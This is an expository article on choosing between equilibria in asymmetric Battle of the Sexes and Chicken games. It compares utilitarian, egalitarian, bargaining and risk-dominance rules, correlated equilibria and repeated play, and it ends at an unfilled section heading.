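# Total welfare or equality: choosing between equilibria in unequal Battle of the Sexes and Chicken games

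## The two games and the two standards

Battle of the Sexes and Chicken are standard examples in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In each game, two players choose at the same time between two options. Each game has two stable outcomes, and the players disagree about which is better. Two firms are in roughly this position if both would gain from a common technical standard but each has invested in a different one. So are two governments that both want a treaty but favour different terms.

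Both outcomes are stable, so stability alone does not determine which one the players should aim for. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" both for how players settle on one outcome and for which one they ought to settle on. A natural way to answer the second question is to compare how well the players fare in each outcome. A utilitarian prefers the outcome with the larger total payoff, while an egalitarian prefers the one where the worse-off player gets more. These standards often favor the same outcome, but when the payoffs are lopsided, one stable outcome can give the larger total while the other gives the worse-off player more.

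### Battle of the Sexes

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced Battle of the Sexes in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A man and a woman have to decide, separately and without talking, whether to spend the evening at a prize fight or at the ballet. The man prefers the fight and the woman the ballet ("the usual cultural stereotype", Luce and Raiffa admit), but both care more about being together than about what they see. Some textbooks swap the events for two concerts, one of Bach and one of Stravinsky. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025), in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game*, reprint the original payoffs:

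| | Woman: fight | Woman: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Man: fight** | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Man: ballet** | −1, −1 | 1, 2 |

The row player (here the man) picks the row and gets the first number in the cell. The column player picks the column and gets the second.

Both outcomes in which the couple meet are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If the man is going to the fight, the woman gets 1 by joining him and −1 by going to the ballet, so she joins him. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. He also noted that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but that in other games the payoffs can differ. Battle of the Sexes is about the simplest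 game in which they do, so it matters which equilibrium the players reach.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each player goes to their own favourite event with probability 3/5. They often miss each other, and each gets 1/5 on average. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Both meetings are Pareto-optimal, but the randomised equilibrium is not, because either meeting would be better for both players.

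Luzzati and colleagues object that the payoffs do not quite fit the story. A man who prefers the fight should enjoy it at least a little when he goes alone, yet he gets −1 wherever he is without her. They therefore split each payoff into the value of company and the value of the event. If company is worth 5 and the favourite event 4, the couple still face the same two equilibria, now with payoffs (9,5) and (5,9). If company is worth only 3, each goes to their own event and the coordination problem disappears. If only one of them values company above the event, there is a single equilibrium, at the favourite event of the partner who minds less about being alone. The couple therefore face a choice between equilibria only when both value company above the event.

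### Chicken

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described Chicken as a sport of "youthful degenerates". Two drivers race towards each other down the middle of a road. The one who swerves first earns the other's contempt, and if neither swerves they crash. Russell was writing about the nuclear policy of the great powers, whose statesmen, he thought, were playing the same game with hundreds of millions of lives. Biologists study the game under the name Hawk-Dove, in which two animals contest a resource and each can fight or back down.

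Luzzati and colleagues reprint a matrix from a game theory textbook that has the payoffs of Chicken, although its options carry no story. With the drivers put back in, it looks like this:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. A driver who expects the other to go straight will swerve to get 1 instead of 0, and a driver who expects the other to swerve will go straight to get 5 instead of 4.

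Luzzati and colleagues remark that this matrix has nearly the same structure as Battle of the Sexes. If we call the options "insist" and "give way", the equilibria in both games are the outcomes where one player insists and the other gives way. The games differ when both give way. In Battle of the Sexes, the man ends up alone at the ballet and the woman alone at the fight, and no outcome is worse for either of them. In Chicken, both drivers swerve and each gets their second-best result. That outcome is equal, but it isn't an equilibrium, because each driver would do better by going straight while the other swerves.

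### Which equilibrium each standard picks

Neither matrix so far sets the utilitarian against the egalitarian, since in each of them the two equilibria are mirror images. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a version of Battle of the Sexes that does. Call it the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes:

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
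| **Row: B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Chicken can be lopsided in the same way. In the asymmetric Chicken, the row player has much more to gain from going straight than the column player does:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Row goes straight** | 8, 1 | 0, 0 |

A welfare function scores outcomes by the payoffs of all the players. If the players get *V*₁ and *V*₂, utilitarian welfare is the sum *V*₁ + *V*₂. Egalitarian welfare, also called "maximin" or "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls, is the smaller payoff, min{*V*₁, *V*₂}. Stastny and colleagues add the condition that the outcome must be Pareto-optimal. (In game theory, "maximin" also refers to a cautious player's strategy of picking the option with the least bad worst case for themselves, which is not a standard of fairness.) Both standards assume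 that the two players' payoffs are in comparable units, as they would be if they were sums of money that mattered equally to each.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? | Total | Worse-off player gets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: both B | 4, 1 | yes | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Battle of the Sexes: both S | 2, 2 | yes | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chicken: row alone straight | 8, 1 | yes | 9 | 1 | 7 |
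| Chicken: column alone straight | 2, 5 | yes | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken: both swerve | 4, 4 | no | 8 | 4 | 0 |

In asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, the utilitarian picks B because the payoffs total 5, compared with 4 at S. The egalitarian picks S because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. In asymmetric Chicken, the utilitarian wants the row player to go straight, while the egalitarian wants the column player to do so.

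Mutual swerving complicates the Chicken case. It is the most equal outcome apart from the crash, and it gives the worse-off player 4, twice as much as the better of the two equilibria does. An egalitarian who could impose any outcome would impose this one. But if the players agree to swerve, both have a reason to break the agreement, because going straight would raise the row player's payoff from 4 to 8, or the column player's from 4 to 5. If the outcome must be one the players will stick to, the egalitarian has to choose (2,5) instead.

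The asymmetric Chicken game also has a randomised equilibrium, which the table omits. In it, the row player goes straight half the time and the column player two-thirds of the time, so they crash in a third of all encounters. Their average payoffs are about 2.67 and 2.5, so the worse-off player gets slightly more than the 2 that the worse-off player gets at (2,5). The condition of Pareto-optimality rules this equilibrium out, because mutual swerving would give both players more. Without that condition, an egalitarian would have to recommend it.

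The utilitarian avoids this problem in this example because the largest total, 9, is at an equilibrium. In many other Chicken games, it is not. Let *T* be the payoff for going straight alone, *R* the payoff for mutual swerving and *S* the payoff for swerving alone. In a symmetric Chicken game, mutual swerving has the largest total whenever 2*R* is greater than *T* + *S*. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-based scenarios for testing AI systems, includes Chicken games with generated payoffs. Mutual swerving alone has the largest total in 61% of them and ties for it in another 33%, while a one-sided outcome alone has the largest total in only 6.1%. These shares depend on how the payoffs were generated, so they are weak evidence about real conflicts. Ties arise easily, though. With the usual Hawk-Dove payoffs, two Doves split a resource of value *V*, while a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove,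 so the total is *V* either way. When mutual swerving does have the largest total, both standards rank it first, but it is not an equilibrium, so the utilitarian and the egalitarian must both settle for another outcome.

The two standards agree in some unequal games. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a Battle of the Sexes with equilibria (15,10) and (1,11). The column player prefers (1,11) by a single point but could hardly defend that choice to anyone else. Two modest assumptions are enough to rule it out. The first is impartiality, meaning that swapping the players' payoffs must not change an outcome's score, so (1,11) scores the same as (11,1). The second is that an outcome that is better for both players scores higher, and (15,10) is better for both than (11,1). Every welfare function that meets these conditions therefore picks (15,10). The same argument cannot decide between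 (4,1) and (2,2). Neither outcome gives both players at least as much as the other, even after swapping (4,1) to (1,4), so impartial people can disagree about which is better.

### Two meanings of "asymmetric", and what a coin can do

People use the word "asymmetric" both for payoffs that are unequal within an outcome and for a game that changes when the players swap roles. These are separate properties. Consider a Battle of the Sexes in which the players get (3,2) if they meet at B, (2,3) if they meet at S, and nothing if they miss each other. Both equilibria are unequal, but the game is symmetric because every pair of payoffs also appears in reverse. The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes does change when the players swap roles, since it contains (4,1) but not (1,4), even though one of its equilibria gives both players the same payoff.

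The distinction matters because symmetric games have a good solution, which Luce and Raiffa described. The couple toss a coin they can both see, and go to the fight on heads and to the ballet on tails. Once the coin has landed, neither has a reason to disobey it. If it shows heads and the woman expects the man to be at the fight, she only loses by going to the ballet. The toss is a simple case of a correlated equilibrium, a rule for giving the players linked random recommendations that each does best to follow if the other does. With the original payoffs, each player's expected payoff from the toss is 3/2. Guarnieri and Luzzati (2018) point out in *Some reflections on the “battle of the sexes”* that Luce and Raiffa called it "equitable".

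The couple don't need an actual coin, but they do need to communicate beforehand, which they can't do in the original story. Luzzati and colleagues cite a trick from the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin. Each player says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they go to one event if the words match and to the other if they differ. Either player can make the two events equally likely by choosing a word at random.

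In a symmetric game, a fair coin is at least as good as any other way of dividing the chances between the two equilibria, by any impartial standard that does not positively favour inequality. If the equilibria pay (3,2) and (2,3), an impartial standard cannot rank one above the other. Tossing a fair coin between them gives each player 2.5 on average, which keeps the total at 5 and raises the worse-off player's expected payoff from 2 to 2.5. Stastny and colleagues go further and say that every impartial welfare function recommends the fair coin, so long as the players can use one. "Recommends" is a little strong for the utilitarian standard, under which a fair coin, a loaded coin and no coin are equally good because the total is always 5. An impartial rule based on the *better-off* player's payoff would even count against the coin, though it would be an odd rule to believe in. In the symmetric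 Chicken game above, the fair coin pays 3 each, which is less than the 4 each from mutual swerving, but the players can rely on it.

In an asymmetric game, the coin loses this authority. A fair toss between (4,1) and (2,2) gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. The total is 4.5, but the utilitarian could have had 5 by always playing B. The worse-off player expects 1.5, but the egalitarian could have secured 2 by always playing S. Each therefore sees the coin as a concession to the other. The Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains, does favour the coin, making it a third option with a principle of its own.

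In the asymmetric Chicken game, by contrast, a fair coin toss between (8,1) and (2,5) gives expected payoffs of 5 and 3. The egalitarian prefers this to a certain (2,5), since the worse-off player expects 3 instead of 2, but would prefer a weighted coin. If the coin lets the row player go straight three times in ten, both players expect 3.8. The utilitarian prefers (8,1) for certain, because any chance of (2,5) lowers the expected total below 9. A public coin therefore reduces the disagreement in this game but doesn't end it, since the players still disagree about how to weight the coin.

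### The equity principle

Egalitarian welfare ranks outcomes by what the worse-off player gets, however much the other player has, so it differs from a preference for equal payoffs. In *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss study an equity principle that depends on the difference between payoffs. Among the equilibria without randomising, it selects the one with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, provided there is only one. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to make simultaneous claims on $100, with nothing for anyone if the claims added up to more. Nearly everyone in his informal sample coordinated on an even split. Schelling thought that a fair outcome helps people coordinate because it stands out.

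Because of the proviso, the equity principle favors neither equilibrium in an ordinary Battle of the Sexes, since (3,2) and (2,3) both have a payoff gap of 1.

Suppose instead that the payoffs at the two equilibria are (9,3) and (2,4). Egalitarian welfare picks (9,3), because the worse-off player gets 3 there and only 2 at (2,4). The utilitarian total also picks (9,3), by 12 to 6. The equity principle picks (2,4), because the gap between the players is 2 there and 6 at (9,3). Moving from (9,3) to (2,4) takes 7 from the row player and gives the column player only 1 more, and the lowest payoff falls from 3 to 2. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself may accept that, but someone whose concern is for whoever has least should not.

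The equity principle can even select an equilibrium that is worse for both players. One of the games in López-Pérez and colleagues' experiment has equilibria (90,100) and (40,40), and the principle selects (40,40) because its payoffs are equal. Maximizing egalitarian welfare never does this, because if an outcome is better for both players, the lower of its two payoffs is also higher.

In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes and the asymmetric Chicken, the two rules select the same equilibrium. The equilibria (2,2) and (2,5) each have both the smaller payoff gap and the higher minimum payoff in their game. A player who chooses S in the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes may therefore care about the worse-off player or may dislike unequal payoffs, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

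## How the recommended equilibrium changes with the payoffs

The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes divides the utilitarian from the egalitarian only because the row player gets as much as 4 at B. To find where the two part company, replace the 4 with a variable *x*:

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: B** | *x*, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If *x* is below 2, both players prefer S. Above 2, the row player prefers B and the column player prefers S. The total payoff is *x* + 1 at B and 4 at S, so the utilitarian switches from S to B when *x* passes 3. The egalitarian always chooses S, because the worse-off player gets 2 there and at most 1 at B, however large *x* is. At *x* = 1,000, choosing S over B gives the row player 998 less and the column player 1 more.

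### Rules that multiply

Game theorists also use two rules that multiply the players' stakes instead of adding them or using only the smaller. The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is the payoffs they get if they fail to coordinate. Those payoffs are zero here, so the product is *x* × 1 at B and 2 × 2 at S, and the rule favours B when *x* is greater than 4.

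John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. For each equilibrium, the criterion multiplies the two players' losses from deviating alone, and it selects the equilibrium with the larger product. The idea is that players who are unsure what to expect will drift towards the safer equilibrium. In this game the row player does best to go to B if the column player goes there with a probability of at least 2/(*x* + 2), and the column player does best to go to B if the row player goes there with a probability of at least 2/3. The lower these probabilities are, the safer B is, and it risk-dominates S when they add up to less than 1, which also happens when *x* passes 4.

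| Rule | Score of B | Score of S | Chooses B when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *x* + 1 | 4 | *x* > 3 |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 2 | never |
| Nash product | *x* × 1 | 2 × 2 | *x* > 4 |
| Risk dominance | (*x* − 0) × (1 − 0) | (2 − 0) × (2 − 0) | *x* > 4 |

The last two rules agree because every deviation from an equilibrium in this game leads to a mismatch, and both players get zero in every mismatch. A player who deviates therefore loses their whole equilibrium payoff, which is also their gain over the disagreement point.

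The agreement no longer holds once a mismatch pays something. Suppose the row player earns an extra 1 whenever the column player goes to S, wherever the row player goes. Meeting at S now pays (3,2), and each player going to their own favourite event pays (1,0). The utilitarian threshold rises from 3 to 4 because the total at S is now 5. The risk-dominance threshold stays at 4 because the row player gets the extra 1 whether or not they deviate from S, so deviating still loses them 2. If the disagreement point for the Nash product is the outcome where each player goes to their favourite event, the gains are *x* − 1 and 1 at B, and 2 and 2 at S, so the threshold is 5.

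The bonus does not affect risk dominance because the rule depends only on which option is best for each player given what the other might do, and the row player cannot influence the bonus. This is one of four conditions that, as Harsanyi and Selten showed, only risk dominance satisfies together in games with two players, two options each and two strict equilibria. The other three are that the rule must always produce a result, which may be a tie; that the result must be a tie in a symmetric game where the players prefer different equilibria; and that making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with nothing else changed, must not count against it. A utilitarian has to count the bonus, so risk dominance is better suited to predicting what cautious players will do than to judging how well they fare.

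### The price of having no rule

Suppose *x* = 4 and the players have no reason to expect B rather than S. They may end up in the randomised equilibrium, where each player mixes in the proportions that leave the other indifferent. The row player goes to B two-thirds of the time, so the column player expects the same payoff from B (2/3 × 1) as from S (1/3 × 2). The column player goes to B one-third of the time, so the row player also expects the same payoff from B (1/3 × 4) as from S (2/3 × 2). They choose differently in five encounters out of nine, and the average payoff is 4/3 for the row player and 2/3 for the column player.

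Each player would do better by giving in completely to the other than by playing the randomised equilibrium. The row player gets 2 at S and the column player gets 1 at B, each 50% more than in the randomised equilibrium. Failing to settle on a rule therefore leaves each player worse off than settling on the rule they like less.

Harsanyi and Selten accept this drawback in a symmetric Battle of the Sexes. They wanted a solution that depends only on the game's mathematical structure, and that structure does not distinguish between the two mirror-image equilibria, so their theory recommends the randomised equilibrium.

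### Adding a public lottery

The players can avoid mismatches by using a coin they can both see. If they both play B with probability *p* and both play S otherwise, the row player expects 2 + (*x* − 2)*p* and the column player expects 2 − *p*. At *x* = 4, the product of these payoffs is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is largest at *p* = 1/2. With this fair coin, the row player expects 3 and the column player expects 1.5.

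Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, arrived at the product by asking what two equally skilled bargainers with full knowledge of each other's tastes should expect. He allowed for lotteries from the start, noting that a "fair bargain" might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. His solution rests on four requirements:

- **Efficiency:** the bargainers do not choose an outcome if another would be better for both.
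- **Symmetry:** if the set of possible payoffs looks the same to both players, they get equal payoffs.
- **Independence of units:** multiplying all of one player's gains by a positive number does not change which bargain they choose.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if they would choose a bargain from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

At *x* = 4, the first three are enough. Halving the row player's payoffs turns the equilibria (4,1) and (2,2) into (2,1) and (1,2). This is an ordinary symmetric Battle of the Sexes, so symmetry and efficiency require a fair coin flip between the two equilibria. Restoring the original units does not change the choice. The asymmetric Battle of the Sexes is therefore a symmetric game with one player's payoffs written in different units, which also explains why the Nash product and risk dominance both tie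 in this game.

For other values of *x*, no change of units makes the game symmetric, and Nash's argument needs the fourth requirement. Take *x* = 5. The product is largest when the lottery puts probability 2/3 on B, which gives the players 4 and 4/3. Measure each player's payoffs in units of what that player gets from this lottery. The lottery then becomes (1,1), the equilibrium at B becomes (1.25, 0.75) and the one at S becomes (0.5, 1.5). Both equilibrium pairs add up to 2, and no lottery over the game's outcomes gives a pair that adds up to more. All the possible bargains therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no pair adds up to more than 2. In that larger set, the bargainers should choose (1,1) by symmetry and efficiency. Since (1,1) is also available in the original game, they should choose it there too, by the fourth requirement.

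In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with a monotonicity condition, which leads to a different solution. The condition applies when the set of possible bargains expands in one player's favour, so that this player could get at least as much as before whatever the other player gets, while the other player's best possible payoff is unchanged. The favoured player must then not end up with less. The resulting solution gives both players the same fraction of their best possible payoffs. At *x* = 4, those payoffs are 4 and 2, and the fair coin gives each player three-quarters of theirs.

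Nash's solution can break the monotonicity condition. Keep *x* = 4 and suppose the couple discover a third event, where meeting gives payoffs of (2.8, 2). The column player's best possible payoff is still 2, and the row player has better options than before. The Nash product is 5.6 at the new event, higher than at any lottery, so the row player's payoff under Nash's solution drops from 3 to 2.8. The row player would have some reason to complain about losing 0.2 because a better option turned up. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead chooses a lottery between B and the new event that gives the players 3.25 and 1.625, again the same fraction of their best payoffs. However, this solution depends on best-case payoffs that the players will not receive together.

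The two solutions also respond differently to *x*:

| *x* | Chance of B under Nash | Payoffs | Chance of B under Kalai–Smorodinsky | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0.40 | 2.4, 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3, 1.5 | 0.50 | 3, 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4, 1.33 | 0.55 | 3.64, 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 9, 1.13 | 0.62 | 6.92, 1.38 |

When *x* is above 3, Nash's solution chooses B with probability (*x* − 3)/(*x* − 2), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky probability is (2*x* − 4)/(3*x* − 4), which never exceeds two-thirds. Under both solutions, the column player gets less as the row player's prospects improve, even though the column player's own payoffs in the game do not change. Only the egalitarian solution avoids this, because it stays at S.

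### Changing the units

Return to *x* = 4 and multiply all the column player's payoffs by 3. The equilibria are now (4,3) and (2,6).

| | B | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | |
| Total | 5 | 4 | B |
| Worse-off player gets | 1 | 2 | S |
| Nash product | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Column's payoffs × 3 | 4, 3 | 2, 6 | |
| Total | 7 | 8 | S |
| Worse-off player gets | 3 | 2 | B |
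| Nash product | 12 | 12 | tie |

The utilitarian and the egalitarian now each recommend the equilibrium that the other recommended before, and the Nash product still ties. Yet the column player's behaviour has not changed. In the utility theory that Nash used, payoffs represent a person's choices between lotteries. The column player's original payoffs of 1 and 2 mean that a certain meeting at B is as good as an even chance of meeting at S or not meeting at all. Payoffs of 3 and 6 mean the same thing, so the column player's choices cannot show which pair is correct.

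Adding the row player's utility to the column player's therefore requires an exchange rate between them, and the players' choices alone do not determine one. If the multiplier is below 2, the utilitarian chooses B and the egalitarian chooses S. If it is above 2, their choices are reversed, so calling B "the utilitarian equilibrium" is meaningful only once someone has fixed the exchange rate.

An egalitarian has to know who is worse off to begin with, unless the standard applies only to gains over the disagreement point. A utilitarian only has to compare the size of the players' gains. Suppose the payoffs are again (4,1) at B and (2,2) at S, but the column player also has 3 in the bank whatever happens. Including these savings gives (4,4) and (2,5). The total is still higher at B by 1, because the savings add the same amount to both totals. But the worse-off player now has 4 at B and 2 at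 S, so the egalitarian switches from S to B.

A multiplier of exactly 2 makes the equilibria (4,2) and (2,4). A fair coin then gives each player 3, which is equitable because the payoffs are equal and efficient because no other lottery has a larger total. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley accepted an outcome as the value of a game only if it had both properties under some scaling of the players' utilities. He thought bargaining itself makes people's utilities comparable, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want.

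The economist Rachmilevitch credits Shapley with showing that Nash's solution is the only one that meets this condition and does not depend on the units. It follows that in two-player bargaining Nash's solution lies between the utilitarian and egalitarian choices. In Battle of the Sexes with *x* above 3, the egalitarian choice gives B a probability of 0, the utilitarian choice gives it a probability of 1, and Nash's solution gives it a probability in between. Nash's solution is nearer the egalitarian choice when *x* is below 4 and nearer the utilitarian choice when *x* is above 4. Rachmilevitch proves a similar result for dividing a pie, where the shape of the players' utility functions determines which standard is closer. With three players, Nash's solution may not lie between the two standards, because one player can get more from it than from either of them.

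Rules that ignore the units of payoffs don't require comparing one player's gains with the other's, but they also can't use that comparison when it is available. Even if everyone knows that a meeting matters three times as much to the column player as the original payoffs imply, the Nash product, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and risk dominance all recommend the same outcome as before.

If the players can pay each other, money can remove the conflict between total welfare and equality. Nash showed that when both value money in direct proportion to its amount, his solution gives them equal profits. With *x* = 4, they should both go to B, for a total of 5, and the row player should hand over 1.5. Each then has 2.5, which is better for both than the 2 they would get at S, and the total is still the largest available. But the row player has no reason to pay once the evening is over, so the arrangement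 needs a contract or some other way to enforce the payment.

### Chicken

In the asymmetric Chicken game, let *t* be the row player's payoff for going straight when the column player swerves. The game is still Chicken as long as *t* is above 4.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Row goes straight** | *t*, 1 | 0, 0 |

The four rules compare the two equilibria as follows. The disagreement point for the Nash product is the crash.

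| Rule | Row alone goes straight | Column alone goes straight | Favours row's equilibrium when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | *t* + 1 | 7 | *t* > 6 |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 2 | never |
| Risk dominance | (*t* − 4) × (1 − 0) | (2 − 0) × (5 − 4) | *t* > 6 |
| Nash product | *t* × 1 | 2 × 5 | *t* > 10 |

Risk dominance and the Nash product now give different answers, because a deviation no longer always leads to the worst outcome. If the row player swerves instead of going straight when the column player swerves, the row player gets 4 and loses *t* − 4. Risk dominance uses this loss, whereas the Nash product uses the row player's gain over a crash, which is *t*. At *t* = 8, the utilitarian criterion and risk dominance both select the equilibrium that favours the row player, but the Nash product selects the one that favours the column player, by 10 to 8.

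The utilitarian and risk-dominance thresholds are both 6 only because of the particular payoffs used here. If the column player's payoff from a crash were −1 instead of 0, the column player would lose 2 by going straight rather than swerving when the row player goes straight. The risk-dominance threshold would fall to 5, while the utilitarian threshold would stay at 6 because neither equilibrium involves a crash. Risk dominance favours the player who has less to fear from a crash, which may well describe how real standoffs end but is not obviously fair.

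Mutual swerving gives a total payoff of 8, which is more than the row player's equilibrium gives until *t* passes 7. When *t* is between 6 and 7, a utilitarian would prefer that both players swerve. Since the players would not do that in a single encounter, the utilitarian settles for the equilibrium in which the row player goes straight. The Nash product of mutual swerving is 16, which is larger than the product at either equilibrium until *t* passes 16.

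A public lottery over the two equilibria makes the rules easier to compare. At *t* = 8, they recommend these lotteries:

| Rule | Chance that row goes straight | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 8, 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 15/31, about 0.48 | 4.90, 3.06 |
| Nash product | 11/24, about 0.46 | 4.75, 3.17 |
| Egalitarian | 3/10 | 3.8, 3.8 |

The two bargaining solutions come close to a fair coin, although the game is far from symmetric in its original units.

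### Private recommendations

A public lottery cannot get both players to swerve. If the players saw a signal for both to swerve, each would go straight. A mediator who gives each player a private recommendation can do better, because a player told to swerve does not know whether the other was too.

Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, apply it to a symmetric Chicken game. Each player gets 7 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 3 and the other gets 9. If a fair coin decides who swerves, each player gets 6 on average. If the mediator instead chooses each of the three outcomes without a crash one-third of the time, the average rises to 6⅓. A player told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives 5 on average and going straight gives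 4.5, so the player obeys.

The same method works in the asymmetric game with *t* = 8. Let *a* be the probability that the mediator tells only the row player to go straight, *b* the probability that only the column player is told to, *c* the probability of mutual swerving and *d* the probability of a crash. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to obey whenever the other does:

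- Row, told to go straight: 8*a* ≥ 4*a* + 2*d*, so 2*a* ≥ *d*.
- Row, told to swerve: 2*b* + 4*c* ≥ 8*c*, so *b* ≥ 2*c*.
- Column, told to go straight: 5*b* ≥ 4*b* + *d*, so *b* ≥ *d*.
- Column, told to swerve: *a* + 4*c* ≥ 5*c*, so *a* ≥ *c*.

An egalitarian wants the worse-off player to expect as much as possible. Crashes help nobody, so *d* = 0. The row player then expects 8*a* + 2*b* + 4*c* and the column player expects *a* + 5*b* + 4*c*. These are equal when 7*a* = 3*b*. Because the probabilities also add up to 1, each player expects 3.8 + 0.2*c*. This rises with *c*, so the mediator should recommend mutual swerving as often as the players will still follow the recommendations. As *c* rises, it first reaches a limit at *a* = *c*. Together with 7*a* = 3*b*, this gives *a* = 3/13, *b* = 7/13 and *c* = 3/13.

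| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3/13 | 7/13 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3/13 | 0 |

The row player's expected payoff is (24 + 14 + 12)/13 and the column player's is (3 + 35 + 12)/13, both equal to 50/13, or about 3.85. A row player told to swerve knows that the column player will go straight with probability 7/10, so swerving gives an average of 2.6 and going straight gives 2.4. A column player told to swerve expects 2.5 from either action and so gains nothing by disobeying. A player told to go straight can safely obey, because the other player has always been told to swerve.

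The mediator barely improves on the public lottery's 3.8, because mutual swerving pays only 0.2 more than the lottery and the players will accept it only 3 times in 13. A utilitarian gains nothing from the mediator, because letting the row player always go straight already gives a total of 9. In Battle of the Sexes, private recommendations help no one, because they would only add mismatches, which pay nothing.

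A mediator can also make both players worse off. In the asymmetric Chicken game, suppose the mediator recommends a crash two-fifths of the time, the column player's equilibrium two-fifths of the time and the row player's equilibrium the remaining fifth. All four conditions hold, so neither player gains by disobeying alone, yet their expected payoffs are only 2.4 and 2.2. Even the randomised equilibrium gives them more, about 2.67 and 2.5. Calvó-Armengol, in *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, describes the full set for games of this kind, in which every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of five extreme ones. In this game, the five are the two equilibria where one player goes straight, the randomised equilibrium, the scheme above, and one that recommends mutual swerving a quarter of the time, with expected payoffs of 4 and 3.75. Correlated equilibrium therefore widens the choice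 of outcomes but provides no rule for choosing among them.

### Repeated play

If the same two players meet repeatedly, they can sustain mutual swerving without a mediator, because each can punish the other for going straight. How well this works depends on the discount factor *δ*, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. *δ* can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

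Suppose both players swerve in every round until one of them goes straight. From then on, they play the equilibrium that is worse for whoever broke the agreement. With *t* = 8, a row player who keeps swerving gets 4 per round. One who goes straight gets 8 once and then 2 in every later round. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

4/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 8 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 4 ≥ 8 − 6*δ*, so the row player's discount factor must be at least 2/3. A column player who breaks the agreement gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. The condition is then 4 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so a discount factor of 1/4 is enough. If the discount factor is the chance of another round, the expected total number of rounds must be at least 3 for the row player to keep the agreement and at least 4/3 for the column player.

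The threat is credible because each punishment is an equilibrium of the single game. The player who carries it out also gains from it, since the column player, for example, gets 5 per round while punishing the row player, compared with 4 under the agreement. This could be a problem if the players sometimes misread each other's moves, because each would gain by falsely accusing the other. Switching to the randomised equilibrium after any violation would be a milder punishment, so the required discount factors would rise to 3/4 for the row player and 2/5 for the column player.

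Stastny and colleagues use this structure to define a norm, which specifies how the players should behave, how they judge whether someone has deviated, and how they respond. In a repeated Battle of the Sexes, the norm of always meeting at B needs no special punishment. If one player goes to S, the other keeps going to B, and the deviator loses that round's payoff without gaining anything. The same is true of the norm of always meeting at S, so repetition supports both norms and doesn't determine which one the players should follow.

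Repeating Chicken can settle some disagreements between the utilitarian and the egalitarian. For any *t*, the row player needs a discount factor of at least (*t* − 4)/(*t* − 2) to keep swerving. When *t* is below 7, mutual swerving has both the largest total and the best result for the worse-off player, so sufficiently patient players can satisfy both criteria. At *t* = 8 the two disagree again, as the utilitarian chooses (8,1) in every round while the egalitarian chooses (4,4).

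Players can also alternate between the two equilibria, which requires no patience because neither player gains by deviating in any round. In Battle of the Sexes with *x* = 4, alternating gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5 per round, the same as a fair coin. In Chicken with *t* = 8, the averages are 5 and 3. Mutual swerving gives the same total, so a utilitarian is indifferent between the two, while an egalitarian prefers mutual swerving if the row player is patient enough to keep to it. But if *t* is above 10, the egalitarian can do better than mutual swerving by having the row player go straight less often than the column player. At *t* = 13, for example, letting the row player go straight in one round out of five gives each player an average of 4.2.

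## Arguments for the larger total and for the worse-off player

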